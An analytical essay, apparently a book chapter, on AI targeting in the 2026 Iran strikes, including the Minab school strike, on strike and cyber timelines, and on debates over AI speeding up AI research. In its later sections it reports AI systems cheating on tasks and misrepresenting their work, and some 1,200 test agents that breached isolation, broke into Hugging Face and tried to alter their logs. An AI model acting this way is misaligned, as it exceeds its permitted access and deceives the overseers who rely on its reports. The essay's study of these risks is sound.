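The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. CSIS does not explain its baseline, which matters because the opening strikes of the 1991 Gulf War were also fast, without any such software. The number of targets a force can hit in a day depends on how long it has had to prepare and how many aircraft and missiles it has within range.

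Later official counts show the pace falling. Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by March 11, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and the White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. That is roughly 410 a day for the 11 days after the first, and 290 a day for the 26 days after that. Software speed doesn't explain the decline, since Maven presumably did not get slower. More likely, planners had prepared the first day's targets in advance and then had to find new ones, or the supply of aircraft and missiles set the limit.

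Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on March 11 that AI tools helped leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react" and that people made the final decisions. The White House claimed that every target was a legitimate military one, but news organizations reported that civilian buildings had been destroyed. The White House's total counts targets struck and does not show how much each strike weakened Iran. McNamara's counts of enemy dead in Vietnam had the same flaw.

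### The school in Minab

On the first day, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg News investigation that the newspaper carried. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults. Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from unnamed officials who described the Pentagon's inquiry to Bloomberg. Many outlets repeated their account, so it looks better confirmed than it is.

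The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. A wall apparently separated it from the compound by 2017, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Some American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. Seven years later, the database still listed the site as a facility of the Revolutionary Guard, one of Iran's armed forces.

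The White House had ordered an overwhelming first attack, which left little time to settle the target list. Preparing such lists had taken hours in earlier wars, but with Maven much of the work took minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Some of Central Command's staff expected Maven to point out old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame. After the school strike, Palantir added a tool to Maven that looks for such faults. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess the danger to civilians, and none of their members reviewed the school site.

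CNN's sources gave a different account of the warnings. They said the Pentagon's software for developing targets did contain alerts to recheck old intelligence, but staff ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Both accounts could be true if the alerts were in one program and the staff were relying on another. Better software might have saved the school if staff trusted the existing software to make a check that it didn't make, but probably not if they ignored its alerts.

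The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had considered whether AI models were to blame, but officials told the newspaper in March that "human error in wartime" was the more likely cause. No published evidence shows that software chose the school by itself. People had failed to update a record, and that error could have caused the same strike in 1991. Faster targeting left fewer chances for somebody to catch it.

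Nothing the Iranians were doing required that speed, since a school and a naval base can't move. Comparing each of the first 1,000 targets with a recent image, at 15 minutes per target, would have taken 250 hours, or one ten-hour shift for 25 analysts. Shared among a staff of 2,000, that is less than eight minutes each, but a staff of 20 would need more than 12 hours each. The cell of 20 belonged to one corps in an exercise, not to Central Command, but it shows how software that lets a small staff do the work of a large one can also leave nobody free to check that work.

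The extra minutes would also have helped only if the analyst had looked beyond the faulty record, which showed a Revolutionary Guard facility. Unlike the Patriot crew in 2003, he could have found better evidence, in the note from 2019 and in commercial images that anyone could buy. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the laws of war require. Obtaining a new photograph was very likely feasible.

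A higher tempo also leads to more mistakes, even at the same error rate. If one record in 1,000 is badly wrong, a force that strikes 100 targets will probably make no such mistake, but one that strikes 13,000 should expect about 13.

The inquiry's findings reached Central Command in April, according to KEYT. In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections, although both houses of Congress were considering provisions to force its release, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. It was still unpublished in late November, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026). By then, a UN-backed mission had found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Until the Pentagon publishes its report, outsiders can't tell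 how much weight investigators gave to AI compared with the old record, the rushed planning or the staff cuts.

On September 16, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI leaves them less time to intervene. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that critics were worried about more than weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. Maven only recommends targets, and a person orders each strike, so it appears to fall outside the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon and the senior-level review required for such weapons. A rule about evidence might help more than a rule about approval. If every fixed site on the target list had needed an image from the past year, someone would probably have noticed the school.

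### Sixty minutes, 31, 21

The military says people reviewed every target in Iran. If so, the campaign was not hyperwar in Allen and Husain's sense. Nilza Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House warned that such reviews could become "a mere formality" if officers just trust the machine. That may have happened at Minab, but the number of targets did not make it unavoidable. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but seven officers working in parallel around the clock could have given each target ten minutes.

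The bombing was closer to hyperwar in Warden's older sense. It was also one-sided, at least in the air over Iran, but American bases came under heavy attack. An Army report describes Iran's attacks on them in the first hours as the most intense sustained air attack on US forces since the Second World War, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. American and allied forces intercepted most of the incoming weapons, but on March 1 a drone they had not detected hit a command post in Kuwait and killed six soldiers. Faster decisions would not have saved them, because nobody knew the drone was coming.

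Faster planning does not lead straight to hyperwar, because approval and missile flight also take time. Suppose a strike takes 60 minutes, with 30 for finding the target and planning the attack, 10 for approval, and 20 for the missile's flight, enough for a Tomahawk to cover roughly 300 kilometers. If software cuts the finding and planning to one minute, the strike takes 31 minutes. If the commander also removes the approval, it takes 21. Getting below 20 would require a faster missile or a closer launch point.

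So nearly three-quarters of the possible time saving comes from software that leaves the officer in place. The ten minutes he takes don't matter if the target is a building, but a missile launcher driving away at 30 kilometers an hour gets 15.5 kilometers from where the drone spotted it in the 31 minutes the process takes with him, compared with 10.5 kilometers in the 21 minutes it takes without him. In both cases the launcher escapes unless something keeps watching it and can redirect the missile.

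The same example shows how Maven could multiply the number of targets in a day without making each strike much faster. Cutting planning from 30 minutes to one reduces the total time for one target from 60 minutes to 31, roughly half. But for 1,000 targets, it reduces the planning work from 500 hours to about 17. Planners can prepare 30 times as many targets in the same time, provided there are enough weapons and enough targets worth hitting.

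After automation, approval takes up most of the time staff spend on a target, 10 minutes out of 11, compared with 10 out of 40 before. A headquarters that is short of officers will want to shorten it, even if the enemy is not moving. This pressure comes from the wish to strike more targets with fewer people, rather than from the rivalry in the combat-speed thesis, and a government can resist it by hiring more officers or accepting fewer strikes.

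The case for removing the officer is stronger when the flight is shorter. If an armed drone is already overhead, two minutes from the target, the strike takes 13 minutes with approval and three without. A launcher that needs ten minutes to fire and hide would escape the slower strike but not the faster one. When a missile is fast enough to reach a ship before the crew has decided what to do, removing the human can determine whether the ship survives. Maven's record in Iran provides little evidence about fights like these because it was mostly used to plan attacks, and the attacker could usually choose when to begin.

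### Cyber operations

Cyber operations have almost no flight time, because a signal can travel halfway around the world through optical fiber in about a tenth of a second. Without the flight, the attack in the 60-minute example takes 40 minutes. Cutting planning to one minute reduces that to 11 minutes, and removing the officer's approval as well reduces it to one. Approval took about a third of the time in the missile strike with one minute of planning, but it takes about nine-tenths of the time in the cyberattack. This is one reason to take Scharre's forecast about cyber operations seriously.

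The attacker may still have little need to hurry. Getting into a well-defended network often takes weeks or months, and an intruder who has gone unnoticed can wait for a person to approve the final step. Speed matters more if the defenders are about to find them, or if the attack has to coincide with an air strike. Faster computing also doesn't speed up some effects. Malicious software can send a command to a power station in milliseconds, but the machinery takes longer to fail and engineers may need weeks to repair it.

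The defender has less choice. In January 2003 a worm called Slammer infected about 75,000 computers within ten minutes, most of those vulnerable to it. It used no AI, only a few hundred bytes of human-written code. The number of infected computers at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds, so an administrator who took a minute to decide how to respond during that early spread would have faced more than 100 times as many infected machines as when he started. Software can cut off an infected computer within a fraction of a second. A mistake is usually easier to undo than a missile launch, although disconnecting a warship's radar during an attack could be just as deadly.

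## 2024 to 2026: the claim that AI research will speed itself up

The Slammer worm's spread accelerated at first because each infected computer searched for others to infect, but the worm couldn't improve its own code. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion requires software that can design better successors, and for decades the case for it was mostly philosophical. Once language models could write useful code, supporters added dates and growth rates to the argument, and economists began to estimate whether the feedback would be strong enough to cause such an explosion.

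### Aschenbrenner's automated researchers

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. OpenAI had fired him two months earlier, and he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Like Allen and Husain, he had a financial interest in the future he predicted.

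In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner argued that AI has to automate only one job, AI research, to set off an intelligence explosion. AI researchers read papers, think of ideas, write code to test them and interpret the results. They do all of this at a computer, so slow progress in robotics or biology would not delay automating the job. He thought AI could easily match or surpass the best people at this work by the end of 2027.

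He expected the change to come in stages. In 2026 or 2027, an AI engineer that was good at coding but had gaps elsewhere would speed research up by 1.5 to 2 times. About a year later, AI would do more than 90 percent of the work and progress would be at least three times as fast. Full automation in 2028 or 2029 would make it at least ten times as fast. The middle stage would bring a smaller gain than full automation because people would be the bottleneck. Even if software did 90 percent of a project instantly, people would still need a tenth of the original time for the rest, so the project could go at most ten times as fast. Similarly, the time needed for approval and missile flight limits how much air strikes can speed up.

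Aschenbrenner thought that after full automation, a leading laboratory could run the equivalent of 100 million researchers, compared with the few hundred people it employed in 2024. Better algorithms had been reducing the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year. He argued that automated researchers could fit a decade of such progress, a 100,000-fold gain, into a year or less. He assumed that roughly a million times more research effort would make progress only ten times faster, which allowed for a lot of wasted work.

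Aschenbrenner also expected that these automated researchers could be copied and could share what they learned, the same advantages Allen and Husain had claimed for AI pilots. He was applying the argument to AI research, which *On Hyperwar* had left to people.

### The Gulf War as an example of a technology lead

Colonel Warden had taken the 1991 Gulf War as proof that an air force should attack everything at once. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a later chapter, Aschenbrenner used the same war to show what a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, 292 coalition troops and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died, and the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000.

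He supposed that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than people, would fit a century of military invention into less than a decade. At ten years of invention per year, a country two or three years ahead would have the coalition's advantage. He thought a lead of a few months might be enough in a very fast intelligence explosion. He expected that the leader could destroy a rival's nuclear forces preemptively, using better sensors to find submarines, tiny drones for sabotage, and missile defenses to stop whatever survived.

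The Gulf War is good evidence that a large lead in weapons can be decisive, but in 1991 the coalition already had stealth aircraft, guided bombs and trained crews. It still spent months moving them to the region and more than five weeks bombing Iraq before the ground attack. A laboratory that designs a better missile also needs time to produce it in large numbers. Aschenbrenner answered that AI would soon solve robotics and that robot factories would multiply quickly. That is another forecast, and the military conclusion depends on it unless the leader can win by hacking alone.

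The claim about nuclear weapons is the hardest to believe. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding each one. If the searches are independent, the chance of finding all ten is about 60 percent. A president would have to trust new, untested weapons to do much better than that.

Aschenbrenner's military argument also doesn't rely on the claim that combat will move at machine speed. In his account, the leading country wins because it invents better weapons sooner, and it could win that way even if officers took as long as ever to approve each shot.

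### The scenario in "AI 2027"

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, published a similar forecast as a detailed story, *AI 2027*, written with the blogger Scott Alexander and several colleagues. In the story, a fictional company uses its AI first to write code and then to do the research. In early 2026 its algorithms improve 50 percent faster than people alone could manage. By March 2027 the company has an AI that codes better than any person, and progress is about four times as fast as with people alone. That September, an AI that can do the research itself raises the speed to about fifty times, or roughly a year of progress each week. By the end of 2027 the company has built a superintelligence, but the system is misaligned, meaning its goals are not the ones its makers intended.

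In the story, the military consequences come before the weapons. Chinese spies steal one of the company's models early in 2027. American officials later worry that a six-month lead could leave the country that is behind defenseless against cyberattacks, or undermine nuclear deterrence. In one of the two endings, American leaders keep using an AI they have been warned about because they fear losing to China, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. The danger comes mainly from the race to develop AI, so it would exist even if every weapon still needed an officer's approval.

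*AI 2027* is too detailed to be likely to come true in every part, but it is useful for showing how much the speed of its scenario depends on the amount of research it assumes is needed. According to *Foom & Doom 1*, *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years of research on the way to superintelligence, which is why the scenario involves so many automated researchers. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts that a different kind of AI will cross the same gap with 30 person-years of research or less. In that case, progress could be extremely sudden even if no AI ever improved itself.

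### When feedback speeds progress up

Whether automated research would accelerate depends on two opposing effects. Better AI increases the amount of research a laboratory can do, but the easiest discoveries come first, so each further improvement takes more work. Economists describe this with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 for whole economies. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to AI:

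growth rate of A = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)

A is the capability or efficiency of AI, E is research effort and θ is a constant. The computing needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, one measure of efficiency, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). The exponent λ determines how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the pace, because some duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β determines how quickly discoveries get harder. If β is 0.5, then once A has quadrupled, the same researchers produce half the percentage growth they did before.

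Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, so that effort rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then a constant times A to the power λ − β. If λ is larger than β, every gain speeds up the next one. If λ is smaller, every gain slows the next one down. Starting from a first doubling that takes 12 months, the times in months are:

| λ − β | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Total for a 16-fold gain |
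|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 31 |
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 |
| −0.5 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 | 87 |

In the top row, each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, so the infinite series of doublings would end in 41 months. As with Chalmers's speed explosion, this means only that the equation stops being true before then. In the bottom row, progress slows but never stops. After ten years, A would be about 26 times its starting level, compared with about 1,000 times under steady doubling.

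The example leaves out the initial speedup from automation itself. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that full automation would at first make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. An eightfold speedup would cut a 12-month doubling to 1.5 months. Even if λ − β were −0.5, so that each doubling took longer than the last, six doublings would take about 25 months, compared with six years without automation. The pace would then be back to one doubling every 12 months.

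So a laboratory could make several years of progress in about two without an intelligence explosion in the strong sense. Showing that the feedback would fade does not show that automation would change little.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers usually report the ratio λ/β, called r or the returns to research effort. It is above 1 when progress speeds up and below 1 when it slows down. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate this with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Its first two papers, which take two months, make it efficient enough for the same computers to run two copies. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two copies finish it in 1.5 months and progress is speeding up. If it takes six papers, they need three months and progress is slowing down. Progress keeps a steady pace when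 each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the last.

Epoch AI's best data come from Stockfish, a chess program whose developers test each proposed change and record how much stronger it makes the program. The number of tests indicates their effort. Epoch estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true figure could easily be above 1. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), the longer paper from which this estimate comes, also gave central estimates of 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. But each of those rests on a single average growth rate, and the plausible range for computer vision ran from 0.8 to 2.4. For the American economy as a whole, Epoch's estimate was only about 0.25.

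Eth and Davidson, writing for the research group Forethought, guessed that r for AI software was between about 1 and 4. The upper part of that range depends on adjusting for improvements made after a model's main training and for new abilities that measures of efficiency miss. Each adjustment is reasonable and might double the figure, but neither had much data behind it. Eth and Davidson also expected r to fall eventually, since the same computers can't keep getting more useful forever.

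Aschenbrenner made a rougher calculation. He thought algorithms had become 100 times more efficient in four years, while the research staff of a leading laboratory had grown perhaps tenfold. That implies an r of about 2. But this attributes all the progress to the researchers, although laboratories also bought far more computers in those years.

Better data may be hard to get. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, noted that counting papers on language models leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields. Many language models, for example, use a technique inspired by work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also objected that the Jones model sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. With enough researchers, it predicts unlimited progress in five minutes, even though some experiments have to wait for the results of others.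 The model also depends mostly on the number of researchers rather than their ability, so it would seem to count a million copies of GPT-2 as a large research staff.

### Computers, experiments and training time

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and automating the researchers would not supply more computers. Ho and Whitfill estimated from the laboratories' spending that computing accounts for about two-thirds of the research input and people for about one-third. In the simplest economic model, these shares make effective research effort proportional to the cube root of the number of researchers if the amount of computing is fixed. Eight times as many researchers would then double the effort, and a million times as many would increase it a hundredfold.

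Correcting for computing also lowers the estimates of r. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, based on counts of papers, were between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI. With the correction, they divided these by three, which gives 0.4 to about 0.6. These are all below 1, so they no longer imply an intelligence explosion.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (September 2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, used the uncorrected estimates. They calculated that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 1.5 years. The paper has more than 20 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They also include Eth and Davidson, so the paper is not entirely independent of the Forethought estimates.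 Chan and colleagues treated computing as a separate question and called the evidence on it mixed.

*Estimating the Substitutability between Compute and Cognitive Labor in AI Research* examines whether researchers can make up for a shortage of computers. If more thought can replace some experiments, a larger automated staff keeps helping, and r determines whether progress accelerates. If every discovery needs a certain amount of computing, extra researchers eventually have to wait for a free machine, which limits the research effort even when r is high.

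Chan and colleagues suggested considering the reverse case, in which laboratories had a tenth of their present researchers and progress would probably slow dramatically. That seems right, but it doesn't show that ten times as many researchers would speed progress up by a similar amount. If laboratories currently have about as many researchers as their computers can keep busy, adding more would help little, even though losing most of them would do serious harm.

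James Bradbury, a friend of Aschenbrenner's, offered him some evidence that a shortage of computers limits AI research. Universities had tens of thousands of AI researchers, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the companies made most of the important advances, and Bradbury thought this was because the academics lacked computers. Aschenbrenner replied that many academics worked on other problems and none knew the companies' unpublished methods. He also mentioned a rumor that Google's laboratory had much more computing for experiments than OpenAI but was not far ahead. The rumor is weak evidence, and neither man could separate the effect of computers from the effect of secrecy.

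Aschenbrenner thought automated researchers could use the same computers at least ten times more effectively, because they could spend the equivalent of months of human time checking their code before running it and learn to predict which experiments would fail. Colleagues at AI laboratories told him that avoiding bugs and pointless experiments could cut the computing needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. But a laboratory can eliminate its bugs only once, so this would give it a one-time gain. More efficient experiments could keep accelerating research, because each improvement lets the same computers run more tests.

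That works only if small tests remain informative. The first Transformer, the design behind modern language models, was trained on eight graphics processors in a few days, and researchers often use small models to predict how large ones will behave. But a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a much larger one. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited evidence suggests a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. Nobody outside the companies seems to know whether experiments have to grow that way. Ho and Whitfill proposed giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and measuring how much they discover, which would be a better test than counting papers.

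Training a large model also currently takes three months or more. In the accelerating example above, the sixth doubling would take only 2.1 months, less than one training run. A company could keep improving a model after its main training, or use some of its efficiency gains to train the next one faster. Aschenbrenner suggested training only a few large models during the explosion and making a bigger leap with each. All of these could help, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much.

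### What the companies measured in 2026

By 2026 there was some evidence from inside the companies, most of it reported by the companies themselves. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote more than 80 percent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. By the same figures, AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. OpenAI said it used AI assistance in practically every part of the company.

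The 26 percent figure reflects a rapid change in who does the work, but it doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If AI took over a random 26 percent of the tasks and saved all the time people spent on them, the same staff could finish about 35 percent more work. The real gain could be smaller, because people have to check the results and probably hand over the easiest tasks first. It could be larger if AI does experiments that nobody would have had time for. Anthropic sells the system it is measuring, and outsiders can't easily check its figures.

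Other results were mixed. Chan and colleagues wrote that the best systems could complete research tasks that take experts hours or days, up from a few seconds in 2023. An automated pipeline had come up with research ideas, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, where the standard is lower than at the main conference. But GPT-6 still failed some OpenAI debugging problems that the company's experienced researchers could solve in hours or days. AI systems also sometimes cheated on tasks or misrepresented what they had done. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) found it unclear how well self-improving systems could make research at the leading laboratories more efficient.

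Chan and colleagues cited tentative extrapolations in which, by the middle of 2028, AI completes research projects that now take months. That is close to Aschenbrenner's date for full automation, but a system that can complete long projects may still be bad at choosing which ones to pursue.

Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, tried to estimate whether AI was already speeding up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers. The lead author works at METR, a group that tests AI systems. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They calculated that sustained acceleration requires each extra point on the index to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. From the speed-ups that engineers had reported since coding agents appeared, they estimated the actual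 gain at about 9 percent per point. Over ten points, gains of 15 percent would multiply productivity by about four, and gains of 9 percent by about 2.4.

They concluded that the feedback loops were "not currently strong enough" for acceleration to sustain itself, but were getting stronger. They called this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it relies on reported speed-ups, which are weak evidence. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had slowed them down by 19 percent. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may still be bad at judging how much time the tools save them.

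Chan and colleagues also thought that productivity gains had not yet reached the threshold, though they expected newer systems to be approaching it. The two papers therefore agree fairly well about 2026, even though one sounds much more alarmed. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean capability that reaches infinity in finite time, which nobody expects literally. Chan and colleagues use it to mean years of advances arriving within months or less, which could happen even if the acceleration later faded.

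Crossing the threshold might not look dramatic either. If λ − β were only 0.1, a first doubling of 12 months would be followed by one of 11.2 months, a difference that existing measures would probably miss. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the general point that AI progress can begin to amplify itself before anyone sees it speed up. Progress can also be rapid without amplifying itself, for example because companies keep buying more computers. The pace of progress in a single year, whether fast or ordinary, is therefore weak evidence about whether an intelligence explosion is under way.

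### Supervising the research

People could lose control of AI research much as Adams expected officers to lose control of combat. Chan and colleagues warned that as people do less of the research, they will have fewer chances to notice problems and less of the expertise needed to fix them. However, laboratories usually have more freedom to slow down than officers in combat, who may lose a ship if they do.

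Chan and colleagues cited the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as an example of what could go wrong. OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorized access to the internet, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The attack shows that a leading AI company could fail to keep its own agents within the limits of a test, but it doesn't show that AI was accelerating its own development.

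### Which abilities would improve first

Chan and colleagues expected that a country could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, especially in cyberspace. They also thought rivals who saw this coming might attack first or threaten to. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposed a policy of deterrence based on this danger.

But AI that gets better at AI research would not necessarily get better at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguished "narrow" capabilities, such as making AI programs more efficient, from "broad" ones that are useful across the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones improved much more slowly. One reason is that the supply of text on the internet, according to Chan and colleagues, will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of AI progress after 2028. In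 mathematics and coding, by contrast, a model can generate its own attempts and learn from those that work, because a computer can check the answers quickly. A model doing AI research can often test a change to a program in the same way.

War provides few such answers, as Johnson argued, so AI could improve faster at research than at command. Faster AI research might still produce systems that learn well from very little data, which would make this limit matter less.

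Cyber operations are an exception, since software can test many attacks on copies of a target's systems and see at once whether they succeed. Chan and colleagues thought AI might become superhuman at cyber operations and mathematics long before it was superhuman in general. If so, faster AI research would probably have its first military effects in cyberspace, where Scharre also expected the fastest changes. An air force that wanted a new missile would still have to build it, test it and train people to use it.

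## 2025 and 2026: how defense analysts and institutions answered

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essays and *AI 2027* both predicted that an intelligence explosion would decide the contest between the United States and China, so defense analysts had a reason to answer them. Most of those who did wrote about AGI, asking how near it was and what a country could do with it. Few asked whether AI well short of AGI could already speed up work on its own successors, which AI companies began to measure in 2026. An analyst can therefore dismiss AGI at length while barely addressing the claim that AI speeds up AI research.

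### A marathon instead of a sprint

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave the best-known skeptical answer in "The Cost of the AGI Delusion," published in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2025. The essay urged the United States to treat its AI race with China as a marathon. Horowitz, a political scientist, had overseen the Pentagon's 2023 revision of its policy on autonomous weapons, and Kahn was an analyst at CSET, a security research center at Georgetown University.

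Horowitz and Kahn fairly described the opposing argument that an AGI might improve itself in several ways at once, quickly surpass people, and let the country that owned it lock out everyone else. They doubted this partly because researchers can't agree on what AGI is, so nobody knows what would count as winning such a race. That is a good objection to a government program aimed at AGI. It is a weaker objection to the research-speed thesis, because a laboratory can measure whether its own work is getting faster without defining AGI.

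They also pointed to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and which seemed to them a normal advance. They wrote that the best language models still had many of the faults of 2022 models, such as shallow reasoning, invented facts and an inability to keep learning. This part of the essay was soon out of date. A year later, Chan and colleagues reported that the best systems could finish research tasks that take experts hours or days, though the systems still sometimes cheated.

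Their argument about what happens after an invention has held up better. Benjamin Franklin showed in 1752 that lightning was electricity, and Alessandro Volta built the first battery in 1799, but most homes didn't get power outlets for more than another century. A German engineer invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, but Ford, an American company with an advantage in production, was the first to dominate the car market. No country kept either technology to itself.

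These examples don't address the disputed question of whether AI can speed up its own development, since a battery can't design a better battery. But putting an invention to use takes time whoever invents it, so armies would face that delay even if AI did ten years of research in one. Horowitz and Kahn cited estimates that more than 80 percent of AI projects fail to deliver results and that 88 percent of pilot projects never reach production.

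They wanted the government to train its employees to use AI, modernize its data and computers, and probably spend billions of dollars on procurement, especially for the Pentagon. They thought China, which planned to use AI widely in particular industries by 2027, was already closer to this approach. They didn't ask officials to stop thinking about AGI, and accepted that money for research, chips and electricity would bring more advanced systems closer anyway.

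Horowitz and Kahn's essay does not discuss the pace of combat, but Horowitz's 2019 article *When Speed Kills* treated fighting at machine speed as both an attraction of autonomous weapons and a danger in a crisis. He is one of the few writers who, in their published work, both take machine speed in war seriously and doubt a sudden leap in AI.

Other skeptics worried about how belief in AGI would affect policy. An article in Lawfare compared this belief with the Cold War's red scares and domino theory. It also pointed out that even if AGI came ten years later than 2027, it would still be earlier than the average forecast in surveys of AI researchers, who put even odds on the full automation of labor only after 2100. Such surveys are very sensitive to wording. In the best-known one, from 2023, researchers were asked a question that sounds nearly the same, about machines that do every task better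 and more cheaply than people, and gave 2047 as the even-odds date. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy* draws much the same contrast with China as Horowitz and Kahn, and describes the United States as chasing superintelligence with chaotic and unsustainable private investment.

### Lindsay's doubts about both claims

Jon Lindsay and Avi Goldfarb had argued that human judgment becomes more valuable as prediction gets easier. Lindsay went further than Horowitz and Kahn in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), which put the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero. Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, published the essay in November 2025.

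He also pointed to financial motives, arguing that AI companies profit when investors believe their product is about to become all-powerful, and that defense contractors profit from the fear that China or Russia will get there first. Aschenbrenner's investment fund fits this description, as does Husain's company in the earlier debate over hyperwar.

Lindsay also accused the believers of contradicting themselves. His main example was Henry Kissinger's last book, written with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and others. They wrote that AI would help determine the order of the world and also that it was an indiscriminately destabilizing force. Lindsay thought the principle of explosion, the rule in logic that any conclusion follows from a contradiction, deserved as much worry as an intelligence explosion. But the two statements are compatible, because a technology can shape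 the world's order by upsetting the old one. Their fault is that they are too vague to test easily.

Lindsay's deeper objection came from the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". A machine has no stake in a war and can't commit itself to anything. Sensors can observe, automated weapons can act, and AI can fill in missing data, but Lindsay concluded that technology cannot automate the full OODA loop because somebody still has to supply the goals and values that guide it.

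Lindsay's argument works less well against faster research than against AGI, which he defined as a single system that exceeds people in every kind of thinking. A program that does AI research needs a much narrower set of skills. It doesn't have to care about its goal, because people can give it one, such as making the next model cheaper to train, and a computer can often check whether it succeeded. Lindsay knew that developers at Anthropic were using Claude to help write software for new versions of Claude, and he called the complete removal of people from that work "a big if". His argument therefore allows for AI research to speed up a good deal while people keep choosing its aims.

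His position was consistent. He thought human judgment was indispensable in war and did not expect machines to replace it elsewhere soon, so he did not have to explain why combat would outpace people but AI research would not. He worried more about overconfident officers, long wars that AI fails to win, and a financial crash when investors lose faith.

### A million programmers at the touch of a button

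RAND, a research organization that has advised the Pentagon since the 1940s, took a middle position on artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, RAND's Mitre (2025) told a Senate subcommittee in March that AGI was plausible, that experts hotly debated its pace, and that the government should plan for it. He based the testimony on a paper that he and his colleague Joel Predd had published the month before.

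Jim Mitre's five problems are a sudden "wonder weapon" that gives an advantage to whoever gets it first, a broader shift in the balance of power, AI that helps amateurs build weapons of mass destruction, AI that acts on its own against its makers' intentions, and a race unstable enough to start a war. He asked the senators what they would do if a laboratory announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers on demand, each as good as the top 1 percent of people.

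Mitre applied the example to cyberattacks. He did not mention that the laboratory could also put a million programmers to work on AI. By Ho and Whitfill's figures, a company with a fixed stock of computers gets research effort in proportion to the cube root of its staff, so going from 1,000 programmers to a million would raise its effort about tenfold. That would be a national security problem in itself, because it could bring on the other five sooner than anyone had planned for.

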